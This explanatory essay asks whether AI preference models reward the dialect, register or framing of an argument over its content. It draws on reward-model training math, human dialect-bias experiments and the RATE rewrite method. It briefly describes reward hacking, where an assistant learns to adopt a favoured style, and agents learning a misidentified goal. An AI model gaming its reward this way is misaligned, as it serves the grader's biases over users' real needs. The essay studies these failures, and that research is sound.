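# Do preference models reward the dialect of a position or its content?

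## What preference models are and what the question means

A preference model scores or compares pieces of text as a stand-in for human preference. AI developers use these models to train language models, by rewarding answers that score well, and to evaluate them, by judging which of two assistants answered a question better. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) applies the term to both reward models and large language model (LLM) judges. A reward model is a language model retrained on human choices between answers so that it gives any answer a single score. An LLM judge is a general-purpose LLM, such as GPT-4, prompted to grade or compare texts.

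An economist and a tenant organiser who hold the same view of a housing law will rarely put it in the same words, and the words are a preference model's only input. The model's score might depend on the text's content, meaning its claims and the reasons given for them. It might also depend on vocabulary, grammar, tone, or hints about who is speaking. These possibilities are hard to tell apart, largely because of how the models learn.

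### How a reward model learns its scores

Preference models are trained on human choices: someone reads a prompt and two answers, and picks the better answer. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how about 40 contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairwise choices, and the dataset covered some 33,000 prompts. The contractors agreed only about 73% of the time, so the training data is noisy.

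Engineers then take a language model, remove the layer that turns its internal state into predictions of the next word, and attach a small layer that outputs one number, the reward. To connect rewards with choices they use a rule that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives it in two steps. Give each answer a hidden positive strength p, and suppose that a judge prefers answer 1 to answer 2 with probability p1/(p1 + p2). Then write each strength as e^r, so that r can take any value. The probability becomes

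P(answer 1 preferred) = σ(r1 − r2), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

If two answers have equal rewards, each has a 50% predicted chance of being chosen. A reward gap of 0.5 raises the higher-reward answer's chance to 62%, and a gap of 1 raises it to 73%, or odds of about 2.7 to 1. Training computes a penalty for each recorded choice, −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), and adjusts the model's weights to reduce the total. The penalty is 0.31 if the chosen answer's reward is 1 higher than the rejected answer's, and 1.31 if it is 1 lower.

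Only gaps carry meaning under this rule, since adding the same constant to every reward leaves all the probabilities as they were. The constant can even differ from prompt to prompt, as Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, point out. So a gap between two answers to the same question has a clear interpretation, while a difference between scores on two different questions has none that the training data can support. (The conversion into percentages also assumes that the engineers trained the model with this rule and have not rescaled its output since.)

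Once trained, the reward model can score new answers without human help. A reinforcement learning algorithm then trains the assistant to produce higher-scoring answers, usually with a penalty for behaving too differently from the original assistant.

### LLM judges and implicit rewards

An LLM judge needs instructions but no training of its own. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, describe three ways of using one. The judge can compare two answers and name a winner or a tie, grade a single answer, or grade with a reference solution. In their tests, GPT-4 agreed with human voters more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with each other. This makes the judge a cheap substitute for a panel of people, but agreement doesn't show why the judge chose an answer, since a judge and a person can both prefer the more polished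 one.

Under the comparison prompt from that work, which Lambert reprints, the judge should consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and ignore the order of the answers, their length and the names of the assistants. The prompt has no instruction about dialect or tone. A judge that only names a winner gives no reward gap, so researchers measure its preferences by how often one version of a text beats another.

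Some developers skip the separate reward model and train the assistant directly on the human choices, using direct preference optimization (DPO). In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) show that the resulting model has an implicit reward equal to a constant β times the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's probability under the trained model to its probability under the starting model.

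### Dialect, register and the dialect of a position

In linguistics, a dialect is a variety of a language that belongs to a region or social group and has its own grammar, sounds and words. African American Language (AAL), which many Black Americans speak, is one dialect of English. Mainstream American English, which US schools and media treat as the standard, is another. A register is a way of writing that goes with a situation or role, such as academic, legal or casual, and one person moves between several in a day. In an example from Bharadwaj and colleagues, exercise "helps maintain healthy blood pressure" in everyday English and "facilitates hemodynamic homeostasis" in something like the medical register.

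Framing vocabulary consists of competing names for the same thing. A writer who chooses "undocumented migrants" over "illegal immigrants" has signalled a side before making any argument. An identity marker is a more explicit signal, a statement or label that tells the reader who wrote a text or which group the writer belongs to, such as "as a nurse" or a byline with a party affiliation.

All of these involve an idea from sociolinguistics, the study of language in society, that ways of speaking come to signal kinds of people. If listeners hear a phrase mostly from lawyers, they may assume that a stranger who uses it has a lawyer's knowledge or faults. Sociolinguists call this indexicality, because the phrase points to (indexes) a type of speaker. The association can be accurate on average but wrong about a particular speaker.

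Political and moral positions pick up such associations too. Take the claim that rent control helps current tenants stay in their homes, because it limits how fast their rent can rise. Three people might put it like this:

- A policy analyst: "Rent stabilisation reduces displacement among incumbent tenants by constraining annual rent increases."
- An activist: "Rent control keeps our people housed, because it stops landlords hiking the rent every year."
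- A neighbour: "With rent control, folks here get to stay put, since the rent can't shoot up on them."

All three make the same claim and give the same reason for it. The dialect of a position is everything else, namely the register, vocabulary and identity signals that usually accompany a viewpoint but could be separated from it. The term "dialect" is an analogy. The analyst's style would work just as well for the claim that rent control shrinks the supply of housing, and a neighbour could make that claim in casual conversation.

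Dialect can never be perfectly separated from content. The activist says that landlords raise rents, while the analyst doesn't say who raises them, and a strict reader could count that as extra content. Zheng and colleagues had a similar difficulty when they asked whether LLM judges favour their own answers. They wrote that a controlled test was hard to build because one cannot easily rephrase an answer in another model's style without changing its quality.

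### Why the training data cannot settle what a model learned

When a person chooses between two answers, the choice records which one they preferred but not why. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) describes this as compressing a rich judgement into a single comparison, from which a model may learn superficial patterns such as a preference for longer or politer answers.

Suppose, for example, that in every training pair the answer with the better content is also the more formal one. Let a reward model's score be a × content + b × formality, and let the two answers in each pair differ by one unit on both. The reward gap is then a + b on every pair. The human choices can determine that sum, say 1, but not how it divides between a and b. For three models with the same sum, the table gives the probability that the answer named first wins.

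| What the model scores | Better content, formal vs worse content, casual (all training pairs) | Same content, formal vs casual | Better content, casual vs worse content, formal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content only (a = 1, b = 0) | 73% | 50% | 73% |
| Register only (a = 0, b = 1) | 73% | 73% | 27% |
| Both equally (a = b = 0.5) | 73% | 62% | 50% |

The models fit the training data equally well, and new pairs from the same source would not distinguish them either. Only pairs in which content and register do not vary together can do that. One way to make such pairs is with counterfactual rewrites, which change one attribute of a text and are meant to keep everything else the same.

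*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves that Bradley–Terry training moves the model's preference probabilities towards those in the data, weighting each pair of answers by how often the data compare them. A pair that never occurs has no weight, so the model's preference between those two answers depends on its starting point and how it generalises.

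Perfect correlation is rare in real data, so in principle a large enough dataset would contain the exceptions needed to separate the two influences. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested how much weaker correlations matter. They took UltraFeedback, a public dataset that rates AI answers for truthfulness and instruction-following, and defined the "true" preference as one quarter truthfulness and three quarters instruction-following. They then trained reward models on subsets in which the two ratings were more or less correlated. At a correlation of 0.9, the models picked the better answer in 67.6% of new pairs of the same kind, but in only 57.8% of pairs where the correlation was reversed, compared with 50% for guessing. With no correlation in training, the figures were 69.3% and 64.5%. At a correlation of 0.6, close to the full dataset's 0.63, accuracy already fell from 67.8% to 59.7%. The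 experiment supports the mechanism, but it doesn't show how strongly the mechanism acts on wording, because it tested truthfulness and instruction-following rather than register.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give two hypothetical cases about register. In the first, professional topics tend to draw formal answers, so a dataset may hold almost no informal answers to professional questions. In the second, the people who rate answers are often the people who asked the questions. Medical experts ask specialised questions and like the jargon-filled answers they get. Lay users might have disliked the same jargon, but they ask other questions, so their reaction to it is missing from the pooled votes used to train the model.

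A good test score doesn't rule the problem out either. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) describes an example from CoinRun, a video game used to train AI agents. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so agents earned the same points for running right as for getting the coin, and could learn the wrong goal. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) found the same kind of failure in learned rewards. These rewards predicted held-out preferences about as well as training preferences, but agents trained on them scored very badly on the true reward.

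*Style over Substance* (2026) examined preferences between written descriptions of people's emotions. A simple rule that used only the length of each description and which AI model had written it scored 65.8, against 66.5 for a judge trained on the full text. The better evidence that trained judges relied on style comes from pairs in which the preference ran against the usual stylistic pattern. On those pairs, they scored between 20 and 42, well below the 50 or so expected from guessing. The near-tie alone would not show that the trained judge relied on style, since two methods can reach the same score in different ways.

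### Three possible answers, and what depends on them

A preference model might reward content, so that the analyst, the activist and the neighbour all score about the same. It might reward wording, so that the analyst's style scores highest whatever the claim. Or it might reward a mixture of the two that varies by cue. For example, it might penalise one dialect heavily, reward technical terms slightly, and give the same score with or without a byline.

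Some evidence suggests that preference models reward content. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models can follow an individual user's requirements. It had a language model reword every answer while keeping its meaning, and the reward models' preferences persisted. But a classifier given only stylistic features could not reliably tell the good answers from the bad in that benchmark, so the result shows that reward models can use content when style offers no shortcut. It is weaker evidence of what they do when style does offer one.

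The answer may also differ between preference models. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) used ten open reward models to score every word or word fragment in their vocabularies as a reply to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The rankings differed widely, even between models from the same developer.

Preference models should be somewhat sensitive to wording. Lambert describes preference training as largely a matter of style, and few users would want an assistant that ignored the difference between a clear explanation and a muddled one. This sensitivity becomes a problem when a model scores one of two equally good arguments higher because of its manner of speaking. An assistant trained on those scores learns the favoured manner even where it doesn't improve the answer. Bharadwaj and colleagues warn of this as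 reward hacking, and add that the same biases distort evaluation when a preference model compares assistants. Under the Bradley–Terry rule, if the neighbour and the analyst make the same claim for the same reason, but the neighbour's way of talking lowers the reward by 0.5, the neighbour loses about 62 comparisons out of 100.

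## How wording sways human judges, and when it should

Preference models learn from people's choices, so they may also learn people's reactions to wording. Psychologists and linguists have studied those reactions since at least 1960. In experiments, listeners have judged a man's intelligence by the language he spoke, and survey respondents have changed their view of government spending when the interviewer replaced one noun. Some of these reactions are prejudice, but others are reasonable, because listeners can learn something true and relevant from a speaker's choice of words. So before calling a preference model biased, one has to say which differences in wording it should ignore.

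### One speaker, two dialects

Two speakers of different dialects usually also differ in voice, fluency and what they say. The matched-guise technique removes most of these differences by recording one person in both dialects. The psychologist Wallace Lambert and three colleagues introduced it in *Evaluational Reactions to Spoken Languages* (1960), a study of attitudes to French and English in Canada. Soukup's *On matching speaker (dis)guises* quotes their procedure. Four bilingual men each read a passage of philosophical prose, about two and a half minutes long, once in French and once in English. Two other men each read it once, as filler. The researchers played the ten recordings to students in alternating languages and told them they were hearing ten different men.

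The students then rated the voices on traits such as intelligence and dependability. English-speaking students rated the English guises higher on several traits, and French-speaking students also tended to prefer them. Each man had read the same text both times, so the gap in his ratings could not come from what he said.

Shared judgements of this kind need not be accurate. *Methods for exploring the social consequences of listening*, a chapter on the history of these experiments, describes early research on whether people can hear personality in a voice. The researchers found few consistent links between speech and actual personality, but listeners agreed surprisingly well about what each voice suggested. The chapter also cites a 1976 study by Trudgill and Giles, in which listeners who did not know a language heard no difference in beauty between its standard and nonstandard varieties. People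 seem to learn these reactions from those around them. This matters for preference models because developers often treat agreement between raters as a sign that the ratings are sound.

Soukup questions whether the technique requires deceiving the judges. While piloting a study in Oman, Soukup played a woman's nephew recordings of her speaking Arabic and Baluchi, a minority language there. He recognised his aunt in both, but rated her as much less educated and a bit more likeable when she spoke Baluchi. This is only one case, but it suggests that a judge can know the facts about a speaker and still react to the dialect.

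### Landlords on the telephone

Listeners who rate a speaker on a questionnaire have nothing at stake. In *Perceptual and Phonetic Experiments on American English Dialect Identification*, Purnell, Idsardi and Baugh (1999) tested whether dialect also changes what people do. John Baugh, a Black linguist who had had trouble renting a flat near San Francisco, telephoned landlords who had advertised in local newspapers. He called each landlord three times, at least 30 minutes apart, using African American Language (AAL), Chicano English (a variety associated with Mexican Americans) and mainstream American English in random order. He gave a different name and return number each time, but opened every call with the same sentence about the advertised apartment.

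The table gives the percentage of calls that led to an appointment to view the property.

| Area | White share of population | AAL | Chicano English | Mainstream American English | Total calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| East Palo Alto | 32% | 79% | 62% | 58% | 118 |
| Oakland | 33% | 72% | 58% | 69% | 211 |
| San Francisco | 54% | 64% | 53% | 72% | 310 |
| Palo Alto | 85% | 48% | 32% | 63% | 263 |
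| Woodside | 95% | 29% | 22% | 70% | 87 |

The mainstream guise did about equally well everywhere, while the other two did worse in whiter areas. In East Palo Alto, the AAL guise did best. This pattern fits better with landlords guessing the caller's race and acting on the guess than with landlords finding AAL less clear or less polite. If clarity or politeness were the reason, it is hard to see why the penalty would reverse a few miles away, unless landlords there were more used to the dialect.

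The same paper shows that listeners can make that guess quickly. When 421 Stanford students heard the full opening sentence, they matched Baugh's three guises to the intended group between 84% and 91% of the time. A further 50 students in Delaware, all white speakers of mainstream American English, heard only the word "hello", which lasted about 0.4 seconds. They picked the right dialect 72% of the time, against 33% for guessing. (They did much worse on AAL alone, getting it right 46% of the time and mistaking it for mainstream English almost as often.)

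The study is limited because one man, who knew the hypothesis, made all the calls. Each call opened with the same sentence, but the rest of the conversation may have differed. Purnell and colleagues also suspect that Baugh's Chicano English was easier to recognise than his AAL, which might explain why Chicano English did worst in four of the five areas. Still, the gap of 41 percentage points in Woodside is large, and he made the same request in every call.

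### An alibi in two dialects

A landlord who hears one sentence has little content to judge. In *Dialect on Trial* (2022), Sharese King, a linguist at the University of Chicago, and colleagues Vaughn and Dunbar gave listeners two minutes of speech. They recorded a 32-year-old Black professor describing his weekend in a way that resembled an alibi, once in African American Language (AAL) and once in mainstream American English. The scripts were close. In an excerpt printed in King's *African American English and the Legal Consequences of Speaking a Stigmatized Variety* (2024), he "went to the grocery store" in the mainstream version and "had went to the grocery store" in the AAL version.

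Each of 116 undergraduates heard one version, chosen at random, with no information about the speaker. Those who heard AAL were more likely to think that he was Black, less educated and involved in a gang. The dialect activated this stereotype without measurably changing how credible or trustworthy listeners found him, which is closer to what a grader of arguments should care about. A majority of listeners also wrongly thought that the speaker, a professor, had no college degree.

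In a second experiment, Dunbar, King and Vaughn (2024) told half of the listeners to each version that the account was an alibi. This time, listeners rated the speaker's character worse when they heard the AAL version, and thought him more inclined to crime. These judgements are broader than the one about gang membership, but they still concern the speaker.

Evidence about verdicts is more mixed. Kurinec and Weaver (2019) had mock jurors read a criminal case and listen to a witness or defendant. Jurors thought the AAL speaker less professional and less educated. But when the case favoured the prosecution, they were more likely to convict the defendant who spoke mainstream English, and found him less credible. A secondary analysis linked AAL to guilty verdicts indirectly, since AAL predicted a worse overall opinion of the speaker, which in turn went with more convictions. King and Rickford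 (2023), in *Language on Trial*, oversimplify when they summarise the result as more guilty verdicts for AAL speakers.

Some of the harm to AAL speakers comes from misunderstanding rather than dislike. King and Rickford describe the 2013 trial of George Zimmerman for killing Trayvon Martin, a Black teenager. Rachel Jeantel, who had been on the phone with Martin until shortly before he died, testified for nearly six hours in AAL. One juror later said that Jeantel often used phrases she had never heard, and that she did not find her credible. A single trial can't isolate the effect of dialect, but King and Rickford also report a study in which Taylor Jones and colleagues tested court reporters in Philadelphia, who must be at least 95% accurate to be certified. The reporters transcribed 59.5% of AAL utterances accurately and paraphrased only 33% correctly. A grader who cannot follow a text may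 likewise judge its content to be worse than it is.

### Non-native English in science

Most dialect experiments have people judge the speaker, but Politzer-Ahles, Girolamo and Spychalska (2020) had them judge the work, which is closer to grading. In *Preliminary Evidence of Linguistic Bias in Academic Reviewing*, they showed academics abstracts with the same scientific content, written either in standard academic English or in English with non-native features. Readers tended to rate the science lower when the English was less standard. The result is preliminary and needs support from larger studies.

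Whether wording should affect a rating depends on what readers were asked. If a journal asks whether an abstract is easy to read, readers can reasonably mark it down for awkward English, but if the journal asks whether the science is good, doing so is a mistake, at least when they understood the abstract. Preference data record choices without reasons, so they mix the two judgements.

### One question, two wordings

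Framing experiments change the description of a choice without identifying a speaker. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked students to imagine a disease that experts expected to kill 600 people. One group of 152 students chose between a programme that would save 200 people and one with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% took the sure option. Another group of 155 read the same options described as deaths. Under the first programme, 400 people would die. Under the second, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. Only 22% of this group took the sure option, although saving 200 of the 600 people means that 400 die.

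Tversky and Kahneman explained this by proposing that people value outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, here set by the word "saved" or "die", and that each additional life makes less difference than the one before. A simple version of their theory weights a gain or loss of x lives by x^0.88, using an exponent they estimated in 1992 for money. Saving 200 people for certain is then worth 106, while a one-third chance of saving 600 is worth a third of 279, or 93, so the sure option looks better. When the outcomes are described as deaths, 400 certain deaths weigh 195 and a two-thirds chance of 600 deaths weighs 186, so the gamble looks better.

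Changing a single term in a survey question can greatly change people's answers. Kenneth Rasinski's *The Effect of Question Wording on Public Support for Government Spending* (1989) used a national US survey from the mid-1980s that asked random groups of respondents differently worded questions. Between a fifth and a quarter of people said the country spent too little on "welfare", while nearly two thirds said it spent too little on "assistance to the poor".

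Wording can also matter to one political group and not another. Schuldt, Konrath and Schwarz (2011), in *"Global Warming" or "Climate Change"?*, asked 2,267 Americans whether the phenomenon was happening. Among Republicans, 44% said yes to "global warming" and 60% to "climate change", while about 87% of Democrats said yes to each. The overall average would show only a modest effect, since nearly all of it came from Republicans.

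These studies varied the wording of a question, while a preference model usually compares the wording of answers. They show that people's judgement of a thing depends on how someone describes it, but they do not directly measure how people grade two descriptions. They also leave open whether people were wrong to respond to the wording.

### Same facts, or different ones?

The political scientist James Druckman separates two kinds of framing in *The Implications of Framing Effects for Citizen Competence* (2001). An equivalency frame describes the same facts in different but logically equivalent words, as with 200 saved and 400 dead. An emphasis frame draws attention to different facts or values. Chong and Druckman (2007), in *Framing Theory*, cite a survey about letting a hate group hold a rally. 85% of people were in favour when the question stressed free speech, and 45% were when it stressed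 public safety.

Someone who changes their answer between two equivalency frames appears inconsistent, because nothing in the situation has changed. An emphasis frame, however, can give them a relevant reason to change their answer. For example, public safety is a reason to restrict a rally, and a person who had forgotten about it learns something by hearing it mentioned. An essay that mentions safety has different content from one that mentions only free speech, so a grader may reasonably score them differently.

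The well-known word swaps fall between the two. "Welfare" brings to mind particular cash programmes, while "assistance to the poor" could include food, housing or medical care. A person could consistently want less welfare and more assistance to the poor. Schuldt and colleagues' two questions also differed in more than the label, since one asked about the world's temperature "going up" and the other about it "changing". Someone who believes temperatures have fallen should answer no to the first and yes to the second. Neither result shows that the respondents were irrational, although careful distinctions like these probably don't explain all of either gap.

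Even the disease problem may not be a perfect example of an irrational framing effect. David Mandel (2014) pointed out in *Do Framing Effects Reveal Irrational Choice?* that "200 people will be saved" can mean at least 200, just as "I have five dollars" can be true of someone with six. The framing effect disappeared in his experiments when he wrote "exactly 200". If readers of the original problem took the numbers as minimums, they were right to treat the two wordings differently, because saving at least 200 people is better than at least 400 dying.

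In a 2004 study, Druckman found that framing effects also shrank, and often vanished, when participants saw both frames or talked to people who had read the opposite one. A judge who sees two versions of a text side by side may therefore react less to wording than one who scores a single version. Soukup's anecdote is a small reason not to rely on this for dialect.

### How wording carries content

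Few rewordings are perfectly equivalent, and one source of the extra content is presupposition, the information that a sentence takes for granted instead of asserting. "The council regrets ending rent control" presupposes that the council ended it. So does "The council doesn't regret ending rent control", and surviving negation is a standard test for a presupposition. Elizabeth Loftus and Guido Zanni (1975) showed students a film of a car accident and then asked about things that were not in it. Students were more likely to say yes when asked if they had seen "the" broken headlight than "a" broken headlight. "The" presupposes that there was a broken headlight, and some students went along with it. A grader who spots a false presupposition has found an error of content, even if the sentence never states the false claim.

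Connotation is the attitude a word conveys beyond what it refers to. "Thrifty" and "stingy" can describe the same person's spending, but "stingy" adds a criticism. It is often unclear how much of this attitude counts as a claim. The rent-control activist who wrote of landlords "hiking" the rent was probably complaining as well as reporting an increase, but it is hard to say exactly what would make the complaint false. Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) met this problem in *Framing the Narrative*, where they swapped contested political terms in questions to language models. They acknowledge that the paired terms may not be strictly equivalent, because a label can add its own characterisation or presupposition.

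A third source is hedging, the use of words such as "may", "suggests" or "in most cases" to limit how firmly a writer commits to a claim. Boosters such as "clearly" do the opposite. "Rent control reduces the supply of housing" and "Rent control may reduce the supply of housing" are different claims, and the second is easier to defend. If the only evidence is one small study, the hedged version is also more accurate. But people also hedge to be polite, or because their teachers told them to, and then readers can infer little about the evidence from the hedge.

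The two uses are difficult to separate even with a careful rewrite. In a 2026 study of AI peer review, Vasu, Joshi and colleagues rewrote research papers to sound more or less confident without changing their findings. (The study shares the title *Style over Substance* with the unrelated one on descriptions of emotions.) An automatic check of factual consistency with the original gave the confident versions 0.965 out of 1 and the hedged versions 0.895. Removing the hedges and boosters raised the hedged versions' score to 0.935, so these markers seem to account for more than half of the gap between the two versions. The check evidently counted some of the hedging as a change of fact, perhaps correctly.

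A dialect's grammar also carries content. In King's teaching examples from AAL, "He be funny" means that he is usually funny, and "I been divorced him" means that the speaker divorced him a long time ago. A grader who reads the first as a botched "He is funny" misses the "usually." Graders therefore need to know a dialect's grammar to judge it fairly, and a translation that drops these meanings changes the content.

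### What a choice of words leaks

In *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames* (2006), Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie argue that listeners can learn something from which of two logically equivalent wordings a speaker chooses, because speakers don't choose at random. People tend to call a glass "half empty" if it used to be full and "half full" if it used to be empty. In one experiment, participants poured water from a full cup into an empty one until both were at the halfway mark. They were more likely to pick the cup that had started full when the experimenter asked for the "half-empty" cup than when he asked for the "half-full" one.

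The reasoning is an application of Bayes' rule. Let H be some background fact and w the wording that the speaker chose. Then

odds of H after hearing w = odds of H before × P(w | H) / P(w | not H).

If speakers use w just as often whether or not H is true, the last ratio is 1 and the listener learns nothing about H from the wording. Sher and McKenzie call two frames information equivalent when the choice between them supports no inference that matters to the decision. In an invented example where the choice does support one, doctors give the survival rate for 80% of the treatments they think are good and 40% of those they think are poor, and otherwise give the death rate. Hearing "90% survive" rather than "10% die" then doubles the odds that the doctor thinks well of the treatment. A patient who leans towards it as a result is responding to a real, if indirect, recommendation.

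This weakens the usual case for calling framing effects irrational. It might also give preference models some excuse for rewarding formal English when the grader cannot check an answer, if formal writers tend to be right more often. For example, 70% of formal answers might be correct, compared with 60% of casual ones. If a grader knows that exactly one answer in a pair of one formal and one casual answer is correct, picking the formal one will be right 61% of the time, compared with 50% for picking at random.

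Graders can infer things about a writer from wording, but this is a weaker excuse for being swayed by wording than it looks. The inference has to bear on what the grader is marking. A grader may be able to tell from the wording that the writer supports a policy, but that belief doesn't make the argument better or worse. Wording also adds little when the grader can check the content. Once someone has worked through a proof and found it valid, it doesn't matter that casual writers make more mistakes on average.

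Judging answers by their wording also harms individuals in a way that an average hides. In the example above, every correct casual answer loses to the incorrect formal answer beside it. Economists call this statistical discrimination, and it can be unfair even when the averages are accurate, which they often are not. King and colleagues' listeners, for example, inferred a lack of education from a professor's speech.

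Training on a signal can destroy it, which is the objection most specific to preference models. Sher and McKenzie's listeners learn from a wording because speakers choose it for reasons connected with the facts. But if a reward model gives higher scores to formal English, the assistant trained on those scores will soon write its wrong answers formally too, and the 70% and 60% in the example will no longer be accurate. An assistant's dialect was also never evidence of its schooling. So leakage can explain why a preference model learned a sensitivity to wording from human data, and can partly excuse the humans, but it doesn't make that sensitivity a good one to train on.

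### A working standard

Sher and McKenzie's analysis suggests asking, as a practical test, whether the writer's choice of wording depends mainly on who the writer is, what the writer knows, or which side the writer takes.

| The choice depends mainly on | Example | What a preference model should do |
|---|---|---|
| Who the writer is | "He be late" and "He is usually late" | Understand both, then score them the same |
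| What the writer knows | "The drug works" and "The drug helped in one small trial" | Weigh the difference if it matches the evidence |
| Which side the writer takes | "Illegal immigrants" and "undocumented migrants" | Disputed |

A preference model should ignore dialect, as well as non-native phrasing that a reader can follow, when it judges whether a claim is true or an argument is good. Dialect can matter when the user has asked for a particular variety or the answer has to suit a situation. Someone who wants a cover letter for a law firm has a reason to prefer mainstream English, and someone who writes in AAL may prefer an answer in AAL. These exceptions don't justify a general preference for mainstream English across tasks that don't call for it.

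A preference model can fairly reward a hedge that reflects the state of the evidence and penalise one that obscures a well-established fact, but it should not reward confidence or caution for its own sake. This rule is harder to apply than the one for dialect, because the grader needs some idea of how strong the evidence is. The two rules overlap if one group of writers says "I think" before everything out of courtesy. The phrase is then a sign of the writer's group, and the grader should give it no weight.

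**Loaded political terms** are disputed because people disagree about how much they assert. On one view, "illegal immigrants" and "undocumented migrants" refer to roughly the same people, and a policy argument that uses either term should be judged on its reasons. Marking down one term then penalizes the people who use it, who mostly hold one political position. On the other view, the terms are themselves claims. "Illegal" stresses a breach of the law and "undocumented" a lack of papers, so a writer who picks either is already arguing about what kind of problem this migration is. Some people also find one of the terms demeaning, and a developer could reasonably want its assistant to avoid demeaning people.

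Part of this dispute can be settled case by case. If a writer applies "illegal immigrants" to people who have legal status, or "undocumented" to people who have papers, the term is inaccurate and the model may penalise it like any other factual error. Where terms differ only in connotation, a developer may choose to favour neutral vocabulary, but the least controversial requirement is that the model penalise both sides' loaded terms to a similar degree. The two sides will not always agree about which terms are neutral or equally loaded, so a measured gap between two such terms is weaker evidence of bias than the same gap between two dialects.

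## How to test wording separately from content

A good way to test whether a preference model penalises a dialect is to compare its scores for two versions of the same text, one in that dialect and one in mainstream English. It is simpler to collect separate answers in each and compare their average scores, but this often gives the wrong result because the two sets usually differ in more than dialect. Using two versions of the same text avoids this only if nothing but the dialect changes, which is hard to achieve and hard to check.

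### Why average scores mislead

Suppose a reward model gives 1 to every correct answer and 0 to every incorrect one, regardless of register. If 80% of the formal answers in a test set are correct and 50% of the casual ones are, the formal answers average 0.8 and the casual ones 0.5. The 0.3 gap comes entirely from correctness, though it looks like a preference for formality. A real preference for formality can also be hidden if the casual answers are better. Collecting more answers from the same source doesn't fix either error.

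The gap is even harder to interpret if the formal and casual answers respond to different questions, since a reward model's scores are only comparable between answers to the same question.

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *RATE*, call the difference between the two averages the naive estimate. What they want to measure instead is a causal effect. Let W be 1 if a text has some attribute, such as formality, and 0 if it lacks it. Each text then has two possible versions, Y(1) with the attribute and Y(0) without it, which are identical in every other way. If R is the reward, the average treatment effect is

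ATE = E[R(Y(1)) − R(Y(0))],

where E means the average over all the texts. In the invented example every difference is zero, so the ATE is zero too.

One can also average the effect over only the texts that originally had the attribute, or only those that lacked it. These two averages can differ. Making a casual answer formal might raise its score a lot, while making a formal answer casual lowers it only slightly, perhaps because the formal answers in the dataset are about subjects where register hardly matters. The ATE is the average of the two, weighted by the number of texts in each group.

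### Rewriting twice

Usually only one of the two versions exists. A language model can write the other, but it tends to change more than it was asked to. When Reber and colleagues told GPT-4o to alter one attribute and "nothing" else, it nearly always corrected typos as well, so comparing the original with its rewrite would measure the combined effect of the attribute and the corrections.

Their method, Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators (RATE), deals with this by rewriting each text twice:

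1. Label each text as having the attribute (W = 1) or not (W = 0).
2. Have a language model rewrite the text to flip the attribute.
3. Have the same model rewrite that rewrite to flip the attribute back.
4. Score the two rewrites, and subtract the score of the one without the attribute from the score of the one with it.
5. Average these differences over all the texts.

Write Re(y, w) for the result of rewriting text y so that its attribute equals w. The difference for each text is

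- R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0)) if the original had the attribute, and
- R(Re(y, 1)) − R(Re(Re(y, 1), 0)) if it did not.

Neither formula uses the original text's score. Both texts RATE compares have been through the rewriter, so both should have lost their typos.

Reber and colleagues tested this with an attribute that should have almost no effect on the reward, namely whether a film review starts with a vowel. They planted typos only in the reviews that did. One review came out as follows:

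| Version | Starts with a vowel | Has typos | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: "It wsa great to see smoe of…" | Yes | Yes | −7.6 |
| Rewrite: "Great to see some of…" | No | No | −5.6 |
| Rewrite of the rewrite: "It was great to see some of…" | Yes | No | −5.6 |

Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2.0 points, while comparing the two rewrites gives an effect of zero. Similarly, across the dataset, as the researchers added typos to a larger share of words, the naive and single-rewrite estimates moved further below zero, while RATE's stayed close to it.

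On several leading reward models, the naive method gave much larger effects than RATE for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller ones for sentiment. Reber and colleagues suggest that the "length bias" of reward models may be mostly an artefact of naive comparisons. RATE is also cheap, at about $60 to rewrite 25,000 film reviews twice.

Bharadwaj and colleagues used RATE to make pairs for testing reward models and LLM judges, and added a human baseline. For each of five features, such as jargon, three people each compared the two versions of 100 answers. The baseline shows whether a model prefers jargon more often than people do. It is less useful for dialect, because people's reactions may be the very prejudice the test is meant to detect.

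### When the errors don't cancel

Reber and colleagues prove that RATE gives the right answer on average under two assumptions. The first is that the rewriter's unwanted changes do not depend on the direction of the rewrite. The second is that these changes affect the reward independently of everything else, so that a typo lowers the reward by the same amount in a formal text as in a casual one.

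Under the second assumption, the reward is f(W) + g(ξ), where ξ stands for the features that the rewriter may change by accident, and f also covers the features that the rewriter leaves alone. The expected difference in reward between the two rewrites is then f(1) − f(0), plus the average of g after one rewrite minus the average of g after the other. Under the first assumption, those two averages are equal, so the difference is f(1) − f(0), the effect of the attribute. The two assumptions are sufficient but not necessary, and Reber and colleagues present the theorem as showing only that the approach can work.

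The first assumption probably fails for dialect. *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises earlier studies in which language models defaulted to mainstream English, and often made grammatical errors and reinforced stereotypes when they attempted AAL. Telling a model to match a speaker's variety may not help, since *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (2026) cites a 2024 finding that this increased stereotyping. So a rewriter may make a text tidier when converting it to mainstream English and clumsier when converting it to AAL.

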